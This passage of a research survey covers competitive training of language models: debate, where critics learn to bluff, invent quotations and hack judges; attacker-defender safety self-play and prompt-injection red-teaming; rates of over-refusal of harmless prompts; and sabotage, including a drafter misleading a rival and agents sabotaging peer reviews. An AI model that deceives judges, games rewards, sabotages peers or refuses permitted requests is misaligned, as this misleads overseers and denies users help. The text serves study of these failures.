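One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while the other told it to make the strongest case against the solver. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it nitpicked in the same way under both prompts.

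The payoffs explain why. When the solution is right and the judge would accept it unanimously, a critic that concedes earns 0, while one that bluffs and sways one vote in eight earns 0.125. A failed bluff also earns 0, so conceding is never the better choice. The program's sampling probably strengthens this incentive. It generates several critiques of the same solution, so if the training algorithm compares them as GRPO does, the critic learns only from differences in how the judge reacts to that solution. When the solution is right, as about three in four were by the peak, the critiques that mislead the judge most score above average.

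The reward also taught the solver to ignore an instruction to lie, as it had taught the critic to ignore an instruction to be honest. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and hide the mistake, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak.

A side experiment suggests that the critic could identify correct solutions better than it could persuade the judge. With a frozen solver and rewards based on the answer key, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When its reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or rarely changed.

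Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't consider a dishonest critic a failure in itself, because only the solver's first answer is used in deployment. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They are less comfortable with the word limit, because a limit that stops the critic from bluffing at length may also stop it from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training will end with the players hacking the judge unless something restrains them.

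### A weaker judge and an extra turn

To see what happens as the gap between judge and solver widens, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written reply to under 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems on its own.

The solver exploited this judge more slowly when there was a critic, but the critic's behavior got worse. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and these tactics easily swayed the judge.

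Giving the solver a rebuttal after the critique repaired some of the damage. The judge's MCC held up best with a critique and rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the solver's accuracy nearly matched the accuracy achieved with the standard judge and a critique alone. In one debate, the critic urged the judge to examine a calculation closely without naming an error. The solver correctly replied that the calculation was standard and contained no mistake, and the judge agreed. But the solver also learned to use capitals, bold text and accusations in its rebuttals. With the standard judge, preliminary runs found no benefit from a rebuttal, presumably because that judge was already holding up without one.

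### The same game with a worse outcome

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and saw the judge deteriorate. The comparison below draws partly on Kenton and colleagues' discussion of that experiment.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the Qwen model itself |
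| Problems | AIME-like | Harder levels of MATH, a competition benchmark |
| Private reasoning | No fixed limit | At most 768 tokens |
| Critic's turns | One, up to 150 words | One or two |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for much longer | Became much less reliable |

In Wells and colleagues' version, where the solver and critic each had two turns, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. It sometimes agreed with the solver in its first turn, then called the solution incorrect in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 steps, the Llama judge began rejecting many correct solutions. The stronger Qwen judge also came to reject many correct solutions, but more slowly.

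Even so, the solver kept improving, because it learns from differences in reward. If the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, most right answers lose, but a right answer still gets a higher reward on average than a wrong one, so training still favours it. The signal is weaker and noisier, and it vanishes if the critic becomes able to defeat every answer, right or wrong.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and judge them well, which they think led Wells and colleagues to limit its private reasoning. The word limit may matter at least as much. When DeepMind's critic had no limit, it hacked the judge too, so both studies found the same behavior in an unrestrained critic. Wells and colleagues used only one random seed and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the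 solver-only baseline.

They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the solver can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously so that neither gets the last word. No published work has tested either idea in this setting. DeepMind tried allowing draws, but in preliminary runs that worked no better than having no critic.

Better debate rules may not be enough to make models argue honestly. Prover-estimator debate is designed to protect the judge from persuasive arguments that are too hard to evaluate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play it, and the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. The game may reward honesty at equilibrium, but gradient training didn't reliably reach that equilibrium.

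### When a critic helps a judge at all

The solver's training signal can be no better than the judge's verdicts, so the first question is when a critic improves them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without any training, on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles). A strong model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its answer unopposed.

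The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it recognizes right answers and wrong answers. The last two columns show the share of its correct verdicts in which it actually checked the answer.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
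| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to summarize. Adding a critic can therefore make a weak judge less thorough.

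Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points. Accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful error in training because it reinforces bad work, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and some of the numbers are fragile. For example, the gain for the first pairing drops to 7.3 points under a simpler judge prompt. The two conditions also went together in every pairing, so the experiment can't show which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update that adds mathematics, reports that debate beats the one-sided baseline only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

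Rebuttals made no difference here, although DeepMind's weakened judge did better with one. The studies may not conflict, because DeepMind measured the effect over a training run in which the critic became much better at bluffing, so the solver had more to rebut.

Human judges may gain more from debate than model judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

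### Making the critic prove its point

A critic can gain from bluffing only if a false objection can win, and *RLAC* (2025) prevents this by having an outside validator check the objection. The critic makes one specific objection, such as that a date in a biography is wrong or that a program will fail on a particular input. If the validator confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the solver 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed.

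This doesn't need a complete answer key. An answer $a$ to request $s$ is fully correct if it meets every requirement $c$, which is the same as saying that it meets the one it is most likely to fail. With $R(s,a,c)$ equal to 1 if the answer meets requirement $c$ and 0 if not, the solver $\pi^g$ and the critic $\pi^c$ play

$$\max_{\pi^g}\;\min_{\pi^c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

The critic searches for the weakest point, so the validator has to check only that.

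The main test was writing biographies, which the validator checked against Wikipedia. On eight-sentence biographies, training Qwen3-8B this way raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. Checking every fact in every biography gave 87% but used almost six times as many checks. A learned reward model with no validator reached 72%.

The gains on code were smaller. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 56.6% over a set of benchmarks after training with *RLAC*, compared with 55.9% after training on a full set of tests and 55.1% before training. But *RLAC* used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, and ran about 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Its code validator was imperfect because it relied on a simulated solution.

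The result depends on the validator. When *RLAC* replaced the validator's decisions with random ones, the share of facts that the smaller Qwen3-4B got correct fell slightly over training, from 62% to 61%. The method therefore suits tasks where a whole answer is hard to check but each claim in it is easy to check. It suits essays and research plans less well, because they often contain flaws that no outside source can confirm.

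Prover-verifier games instead protect the judge by training it. In a 2024 version by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, a small verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones using mathematics problems with known answers. A larger prover learned to convince it, sometimes with correct solutions and sometimes, in a "sneaky" role, with wrong ones. The verifier then trained on the solutions that had fooled it. Elasky and colleagues point out that the method is meant to produce reasoning a weaker checker can follow, more than true conclusions. Training the verifier also requires known answers, so the method doesn't solve the original problem by itself.

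### Does the critic need to keep learning?

The evidence conflicts on whether an ordinary, untrained critic works as well as one that trains alongside the solver. If it does, developers could avoid most of the trouble with bluffing.

The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then picking the solutions that the judge scored highest, as training gradually would. On programming problems, solutions picked by the judge's score alone won more often but were correct less often. Adding an unoptimized critic removed this effect. Picking the most damaging critiques made no detectable further difference. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit.

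In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, training the solver against a frozen critic gave results similar to or worse than training without a critic. They conclude that the critic must be trained alongside the solver.

*RLAC* shows how a frozen critic can fail. In the biography test, the validator soon found that about 81% of the facts a frozen critic challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for a critic that kept training. The solver had learned to avoid the kinds of mistake the frozen critic looked for. It also wrote less, averaging 17.8 correct facts per biography against 21.6 with the learning critic, although the share of correct facts was about the same. On code, the frozen critic found real errors with 42% of its test cases at first and 34% after three rounds, while the learning critic stayed above 39%. The effect on the solver was small. On one benchmark, it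 solved 92.1% of problems with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning critic, a difference of two problems out of 164.

The length of training probably explains much of the disagreement. Thousands of training steps can teach a solver a trick that works on every question, while picking the best of a few dozen samples can't. A critic can respond to such a trick only if it is learning too and both models keep trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that two already misaligned models could instead collude to fool the judge.

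## Attackers and defenders in safety training

In safety training, an attacker model writes a prompt meant to draw an unsafe reply, a defender model answers it, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker moves first, whereas a critic in a debate responds to an existing answer. The attacker earns reward if the reply is harmful, and the defender earns reward if it is safe and, in the better designs, also useful.

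Developers have usually alternated between attack and defence in safety training. People or programs find prompts that get past a model's safeguards (jailbreaks), and the developers then train the model to resist them. Its training always lags the attacks by one round, and it may learn to recognize only the jailbreaks it has seen. If the attacker and defender train together, each new defence changes which attacks earn reward.

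### One round of Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both roles, in a system called Self-RedTeam:

1. The attacker gets a plain request and rewrites it. A harmful request must stay harmful but look innocent. A harmless one must stay harmless but look suspicious.
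2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. Both sides reason privately first.
3. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. The defender gains or loses points for harm and for refusing (or not refusing) appropriately. The attacker gets exactly the opposite.

Both models also receive smaller rewards for formatting, and the attacker receives one for keeping the request's original intent. Half of the requests go to the defender without passing through the attacker.

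### The equilibrium theorem

The theory behind the system uses a simpler reward. Let $r(x,y)$ be −1 if the reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is unsafe, and 0 or more if it is safe, with a bare refusal earning exactly 0. The attacker $\pi_A$ and the defender $\pi_D$ play

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The theorem says that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof is short:

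1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $x_0$.
2. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible reward. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender is earning −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would earn at least 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

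The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but a language model samples its replies. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose there are two prompts. The best safe reply to the first is a refusal, worth 0, and a helpful answer to the second is worth 1. The attacker always sends the first prompt and the defender refuses it. If the defender would answer the second prompt helpfully half the time and unsafely the other half, for an average reward of 0, the attacker gains nothing by switching, so this is an equilibrium even though the defender is unsafe.

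### What the proof needs

The proof works only if every prompt has a safe reply, and it uses refusal as that reply. Refusal is usually safe, but not always, for example when someone describes a medical emergency. A bigger problem is that the real training reward penalizes refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues treat the extra reward terms as limits on the strategies each side may use, and say the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of those limits is that the defender may not refuse harmless prompts, which rules out the refuse-everything defender in step 3. The proof needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely, but telling the two apart is the hard part of the defender's task.

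The proof also depends on the reward model being right. In the theorem, a reply is safe if the reward model scores it at 0 or above, so a harmful reply that the reward model misses counts as safe.

Finally, the theorem applies only at an equilibrium, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Self-RedTeam may fall short because it trains for 200 steps and penalizes drift from the original model. Players in such games can also cycle through strategies without settling. By the end of training, the defender's replies passed as harmless nearly 100% of the time. Yet the five trained models gave harmful replies 21% to 54% of the time on the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a public dataset that also supplied the plain requests for training. An attacker playing its best response would have found prompts like these, so training stopped well short of equilibrium.

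### Refusing everything

The theorem does not guarantee that the defender is useful. In the two-prompt example, a defender that refuses both prompts is also at equilibrium, because the attacker never sends the one that deserves an answer.

A reward based only on harm pushes training toward this outcome. The table gives the defender's reward in Self-RedTeam, with an invented weight of 1 on each term:

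| Prompt | Reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Answers | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the defender can't tell whether a prompt is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is $p$. With the harm term alone, refusing earns 1 and answering earns $1-2p$ on average, so refusing is better whenever there is any risk. With both terms, refusing earns $2p$ on average and answering earns $2-4p$, so answering is better when $p$ is below one third.

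Once a defender refuses everything, every attack fails and gets the same reward, so the attacker has nothing to learn from. Training then stalls, and the model is useless because it refuses harmless requests too.

The full reward is still zero-sum, because the attacker also gains when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. Training includes harmless prompts and penalizes the defender for refusing them, which prevents it from refusing everything. Rewarding the attacker for preserving the intent of each request keeps it from making every request harmful.

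Training a model against an attacker can make it refuse harmless prompts. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 98% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. After Liu and colleagues trained it, it answered 85% if it had been trained with private reasoning and 53% if it had been trained without. The version without private reasoning gave harmful replies to only 2% of the disguised harmful prompts, compared with 14% for the other version, so a low attack success rate means little without the results on harmless prompts.

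### When the attacker wins with gibberish

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the paper on Meta's AdvGame system, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that the reward shouldn't be zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, including when the defender produces nonsense instead of a good answer or a good refusal. An attacker could then earn reward by confusing the defender instead of finding a safety flaw.

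AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. A nonsense reply does neither, so it earns the attacker little. The attacker and defender are separate models because Paulus and colleagues think a model that can write good attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender. A judge compares two replies at a time instead of scoring each one separately.

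The argument about nonsense is plausible, but the paper has no run that uses a zero-sum reward and keeps everything else the same.

### Robustness and helpfulness

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender alone, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All figures are percentages. "Chat data" means that the model also trained on ordinary conversations it had written before the safety training.

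| Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, HarmBench attacks | Harmless look-alikes answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender alone | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender alone, chat data | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, chat data | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Safety training without chat data lowered general helpfulness by about 15 points with or without an attacker, so the contest didn't cause that drop. Adding chat data restored helpfulness but lost some of the safety gains.

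The advantage of self-play is less consistent on other models. With chat data, self-play led on WildJailbreak by 8 points for the 7B Qwen model and 5 for Llama, but was slightly behind on HarmBench's attacks for both. The defender trained alone seems to have seen only the plain requests, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of an improving attacker from the benefit of seeing any disguised prompts at all.

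AdvGame's defenders did much better in Meta's tests, which used GPT-4o to judge harm. The first four rows show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. Higher is better in the last two. PAIR refines readable prompts against the model under test, while GCG searches for attack strings, which are often unreadable.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
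|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Harmless look-alikes answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Arena-Hard (helpfulness) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

The reward design should not get credit for this whole gap, because the training setups also differed. AdvGame trained for up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, while a Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four similar GPUs, and AdvGame's judge was several times larger. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, and its defender was no better than Self-RedTeam's against the unreadable strings in the GCG row.

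Llama became safer, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts that look dangerous. Paulus and colleagues blame a weak attacker, which wrote too few convincing prompts of this kind.

In the largest test, OpenAI trained an attacker with about as much computation as the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, July 2026). The attacker mainly practised prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The defender earns reward for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the user's task, so it can't win by refusing to work.

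OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time:

- GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition, once the researchers had corrected one grading error.
- When GPT-Red itself attacked in the same scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time.
- On held-out tests, which included stronger attacks than those in training and whole types of task left out of it, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89%.
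- On one category of attack that GPT-Red discovered, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9%.

These figures compare whole models that differ in many other ways. GPT-5.6 also learned from attacks that GPT-Red produced for it, and wasn't among the defenders that GPT-Red trained against. Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal but give no figure for it, so it's hard to tell whether the more robust model also refuses more harmless requests.

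### Does the attacker have to improve?

AdvGame has the cleanest test of whether an improving attacker helps the defender. In one run, the attacker learned only to produce prompts in the right format and never got better at attacking. Compared with training against an improving attacker, the defender's failure rate rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, while its helpfulness stayed about the same. Two technical choices had larger effects on WildJailbreak, where failures reached 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time and 49.5% when the models generated their training text with their latest parameters instead of a running average of recent ones.

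Wallace and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a smaller GPT-5-series defender. The defender became more robust when the attackers trained alongside it than when they were frozen, even if the frozen attackers could test drafts on it before submitting. Models also learned less from fixed opponents in the poker and biography experiments.

In the Microsoft paper *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a defender quickly dominates an untrained attacker, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. Skipping that step raised the defender's average failure rate on WildJailbreak from 22% to 32%, though the three runs without it varied too much to be sure how large the effect is.

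Replacing a 7B attacker with a 14B one lowered the same defender's failure rate from 32% to 21%. But the defender also answered fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 89% instead of 96%, so it may have become more cautious as well as better at telling the two apart.

### From one defender to several

A competitive reward trains a model to beat its current opponent. If one kind of attack keeps working, the reward gives the attacker no incentive to find others, so the defender gets no training against them.

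Training an attacker against a defender that is also learning can help keep its attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. But the other two groups saw attacks narrow even when the defender was learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two existing methods for keeping a model's word choices varied, and neither restored variety in the attacks, because an attacker can phrase one strategy in many ways. They think this lack of variety may be why their defender remained weak against unfamiliar styles of jailbreak.

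In OpenAI's preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding several defenders with different strengths led it to look for each one's particular weakness. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so the variety in attacks came from differences between the defenders rather than from their improvement. Training against many defenders also reduces the attacker's incentive to memorize one model's quirks. OpenAI found that attackers trained without a learning defender did worse against models they hadn't trained against.

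OpenAI also saw little sign of cycling, since later versions of the attacker did better against nearly all versions of the defender.

### What the judge counts as safe

The attacker and defender both learn whatever the judge rewards. Self-RedTeam's classifier rewards refusing a harmful request. AdvGame's judge gives a plain refusal only 3 to 5 points out of 10, and gives its highest scores to replies that decline the dangerous part and offer something related and safe. The two methods therefore train different safety behaviour, and more competition wouldn't remove that difference.

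A judge can also be wrong in ways that a model learns to exploit, as in debate training. Liu and colleagues tested for this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a different classifier while still measuring harm with WildGuard. The failure rate on WildJailbreak was 44%, compared with 49% when WildGuard also supplied the reward, so the gains don't come only from exploiting the training judge's errors. The two classifiers were trained for the same purpose, though, and may make the same mistakes.

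When AdvGame's judge scored replies one at a time, the training curves looked better than with paired comparisons, but the finished defender was less safe and less helpful. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which Paulus and colleagues saw as a warning sign of reward hacking. Paired comparison did not protect against reward hacking in DeepMind's debate experiment, perhaps because the judge there was smaller than the solver, while AdvGame's was much larger than the models it scored.

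Attackers also exploit scorers. Wallace and colleagues use programs and language models to detect attacks that change something a real adversary couldn't reach, and give those attacks no reward. Their attackers also learned to look for ambiguously worded instructions, where an automatic checker would mark a reasonable reply as a violation. The attacker then wins without finding a safety flaw, and the penalty trains the defender to satisfy the checker.

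## Winning by harming the rival or misleading an audience

A model can win a contest without solving the problem better, either by making its rival do worse, which economists call sabotage, or by misleading whoever picks the winner. An attacker in safety training is supposed to make its opponent fail, but in most other competitive training the designer wants both models to improve. A reward for finishing ahead is the same whether the model improved its own answer or made its rival's worse.

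### What relative pay is good for

A rank-order tournament pays people by rank instead of by how much they produce, as promotions often do. Ranking appeals to employers because it removes luck that all the contestants share. Suppose two salespeople work in the same market, and each one's sales depend on effort, on the state of the market (with variance $\sigma_m^2$) and on personal luck (with variance $\sigma_o^2$). Pay based on a person's own sales has a variance proportional to $\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_o^2$. Pay based on the difference between their sales has a variance proportional to $2\sigma_o^2$, because the market's effect cancels but the rival's luck is added. Relative pay is therefore less noisy when the market varies more than personal luck does.

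For a language model, problem difficulty is the counterpart of the market. Subtracting a rival's score on the same problem removes some of the effect of difficulty.

GRPO already removes the effect of a problem's difficulty, which all attempts at it share, by subtracting the group mean. If each attempt's own noise has variance $\sigma_o^2$, comparing one attempt with the average of eight others leaves a variance of $(1+\tfrac18)\sigma_o^2$, against $2\sigma_o^2$ for a comparison with a single rival. GRPO works like a tournament among a model's own attempts, and because the model writes them separately, no attempt can harm another. The main economic argument for relative pay therefore gives little reason to add a second model.

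### The incentive to sabotage

Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economics literature, write contestant $i$'s payoff as

$$\pi_i = w_2 + p_i(e,s)\,\Delta w - c_i(e_i, s_i)$$

Here $w_2$ is the loser's prize, $\Delta w$ is the extra amount the winner gets, and $p_i$ is the chance of winning. That chance depends on everyone's productive effort $e$ and on everyone's sabotage $s$, both of which have a cost $c_i$. A contestant sabotages rival $j$ up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it gains:

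$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_{ij}}\,\Delta w = \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial s_{ij}}$$

Sabotage should therefore rise with the prize gap and fall with its cost, and the evidence mostly agrees. When Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and committed more fouls. When judo's rules changed in 2009 to allow one defensive offence without a penalty, such offences became more common. (Counting fouls and defensive play as sabotage is a loose use of the word, but field data from workplaces hardly exist.)

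In one laboratory experiment discussed in *Nice guys don't always finish last* (Klunover, 2020), only about half of the participants who could sabotage others did so. In Klunover's own model, contestants who refuse to sabotage can be slightly more likely to win a knockout tournament than those who do sabotage. In an example with two contestants of each type, there is a 53% chance that one of the two who refuse wins. They would spend less than a saboteur against the same opponent in the final, so reaching the final is worth more to them and they try harder in the first round.

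That reassurance doesn't carry over to training a language model. It depends on sabotage taking extra effort, and a model can write a misleading paragraph as easily as an honest one. Scruples also matter less, because RL reinforces whatever scored well, including a draft that misled its reader by accident.

### A drafter that gains when its reader fails

Sabotage needs a channel, and a draft that the rival reads is an obvious one. Suppose a drafter writes draft $a$, a challenger reads it and writes solution $b$, and the drafter earns $c(a) - c(b)$. If the drafter solves a share $p$ of problems and the challenger a share $q$, the drafter earns $p - q$ on average. A misleading style of drafting that cuts the challenger's success rate to $q'$ earns the drafter an extra $q - q'$. If misleading also lowers the drafter's own success rate to $p'$, it still pays whenever

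$$q - q' > p - p'$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, an honest drafter's reward is −0.1. If the drafter lowers the challenger's $q$ to 0.4, its reward rises to +0.1. Even if its own $p$ also fell to 0.35, its reward would be −0.05, still higher than the honest drafter's.

In a format like Agon's, the drafter can mislead the challenger without losing any accuracy, because the verifier checks only the final answer and the challenger receives only a summary with that answer removed. If the right answer is 12, the drafter can end its solution with 12 and write a plausible summary that leads to 15.

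The challenger's score doesn't cancel out here, as a rival's score does when two models work separately, because it depends on what the drafter wrote. With $q(a)$ for the challenger's success rate after reading draft $a$, the average update to the drafter, before normalization, is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_a[c(a)] \;-\; \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_a[q(a)]$$

The first term trains the drafter to be right, and the second trains it to write drafts that make the challenger wrong.

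The second term matters most on problems the drafter has already mastered. Suppose all eight drafts are right, and the challenger fails after reading four of them. Under an own-answer reward, all eight drafts get the same reward, so the group produces no update. Under $c(a) - c(b)$, the rewards are 1 and 0, so the four drafts that preceded a failure get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. These updates average out if the failures have nothing to do with the drafts, but if some drafts did mislead the challenger, training makes those drafts more probable.

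A challenger trained against such drafts would probably learn to ignore them, and the exchange would then stop being useful. Similarly, economists find that people put in less productive effort when they expect sabotage.

### Which remedies carry over

Agon avoids the problem by rewarding the drafter only for its own answer. Other designs give the drafter a reason to help. In CORY, the pioneer shares the observer's score, so misleading the observer would lower its own reward. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (2010) argues similarly that committing to pay everyone on a human team the same removes the incentive to undermine a colleague. However, any team reward also weakens the incentive to learn.

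Economists have proposed several remedies for contests that keep relative pay. The best known comes from Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), which showed that narrowing pay differences among workers whose pay depends on comparison reduces uncooperative behaviour. The equivalent for a drafter is to shrink the rival's part of the reward, to $c(a) - \lambda c(b)$ with a small $\lambda$. Misleading the challenger then raises the drafter's expected reward only if $\lambda(q - q') > p - p'$, so a small $\lambda$ can deter it when it lowers the drafter's own accuracy.

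The remedy can fail completely under GRPO. With the same eight correct drafts, the rewards are now 1 after a failure and $1-\lambda$ after a success, and dividing by the standard deviation turns them back into +1 and −1, however small $\lambda$ is. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so a small $\lambda$ would keep the updates small.

Adding contestants is another remedy for sabotage when each act harms only one rival. Working harder improves a contestant's position against every rival, while sabotaging one rival improves it only against that rival and also helps the other contestants, so sabotage becomes less attractive as the field grows. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the size of the tournament made no difference when laboratory sabotage lowered every opponent's output at once. A misleading draft that several challengers read works the same way, because it harms all of them at once.

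Separating the contestants would keep them from harming each other, as it can in a firm that has offices in different cities compete. But under GRPO, the conversion bonus does little unless the challenger can see the drafts. Comparing a model with a fixed outside standard that it can't influence also works. Elo-Evolve does something like this, because its opponents' answers were written before training began.

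The remaining option is to penalize misleading summaries, which requires detecting them. A program that checks final answers can't do that, so a judge would have to, and a model can mislead a judge too.

### Do models sabotage each other?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a drafter on $c(a) - c(b)$ and measured whether its drafts became misleading. The closest evidence comes from contests in which competitors rate each other, where the simplest way to sabotage a rival is to underrate it.

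People in large online contests also sabotage their rivals. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analysed 38 million ratings made by 75,000 people over ten years on Threadless, a site where people submit designs to contests and rate one another's entries. Less skilled members tended to promote their own work. As members became more skilled, they shifted to sabotaging their closest competitors, while staying lenient toward entrants who were no threat. Riedl and colleagues used changes in the site's rating rules and incentives to rule out other explanations.

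The limits of the rating scale explain part of the pattern. If ratings run from 0 to 1, a design worth 0.3 gains 0.7 when its own maker gives it the top rating, while a design worth 0.8 gains only 0.2. A rating of zero takes 0.8 away from the better design and 0.3 from the worse one. Weak entrants therefore gain more by overrating their own designs, and rivals can do more damage by underrating strong ones.

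*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) had fifty language-model agents review papers over ten rounds. The prompt gave reviewers an explicit option to sabotage a rival's paper, and two groups of five agents formed rings of allies. In two versions of the simulation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took the sabotage option 12% and 20% of the time when it was outside a ring, and 75% and 80% of the time when it was in one.

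Members of a ring have a reason to sabotage outsiders, since they share the gains. But when the prompt told them to count only their own papers, they still sabotaged 39% of the time. This shows that a current model will harm a peer when the rules reward it, and that the rate depends heavily on whom the model regards as an ally. The models were prompted, not trained on the outcome, and sabotage was a built-in option in the simulation, so the result doesn't show that training would lead a model to discover sabotage by itself.

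### Competing for a proxy

The people on Threadless who rated up their own designs used the second way to get ahead without doing better. They put misleading ratings into the process that chose the winner, without harming anyone's work.

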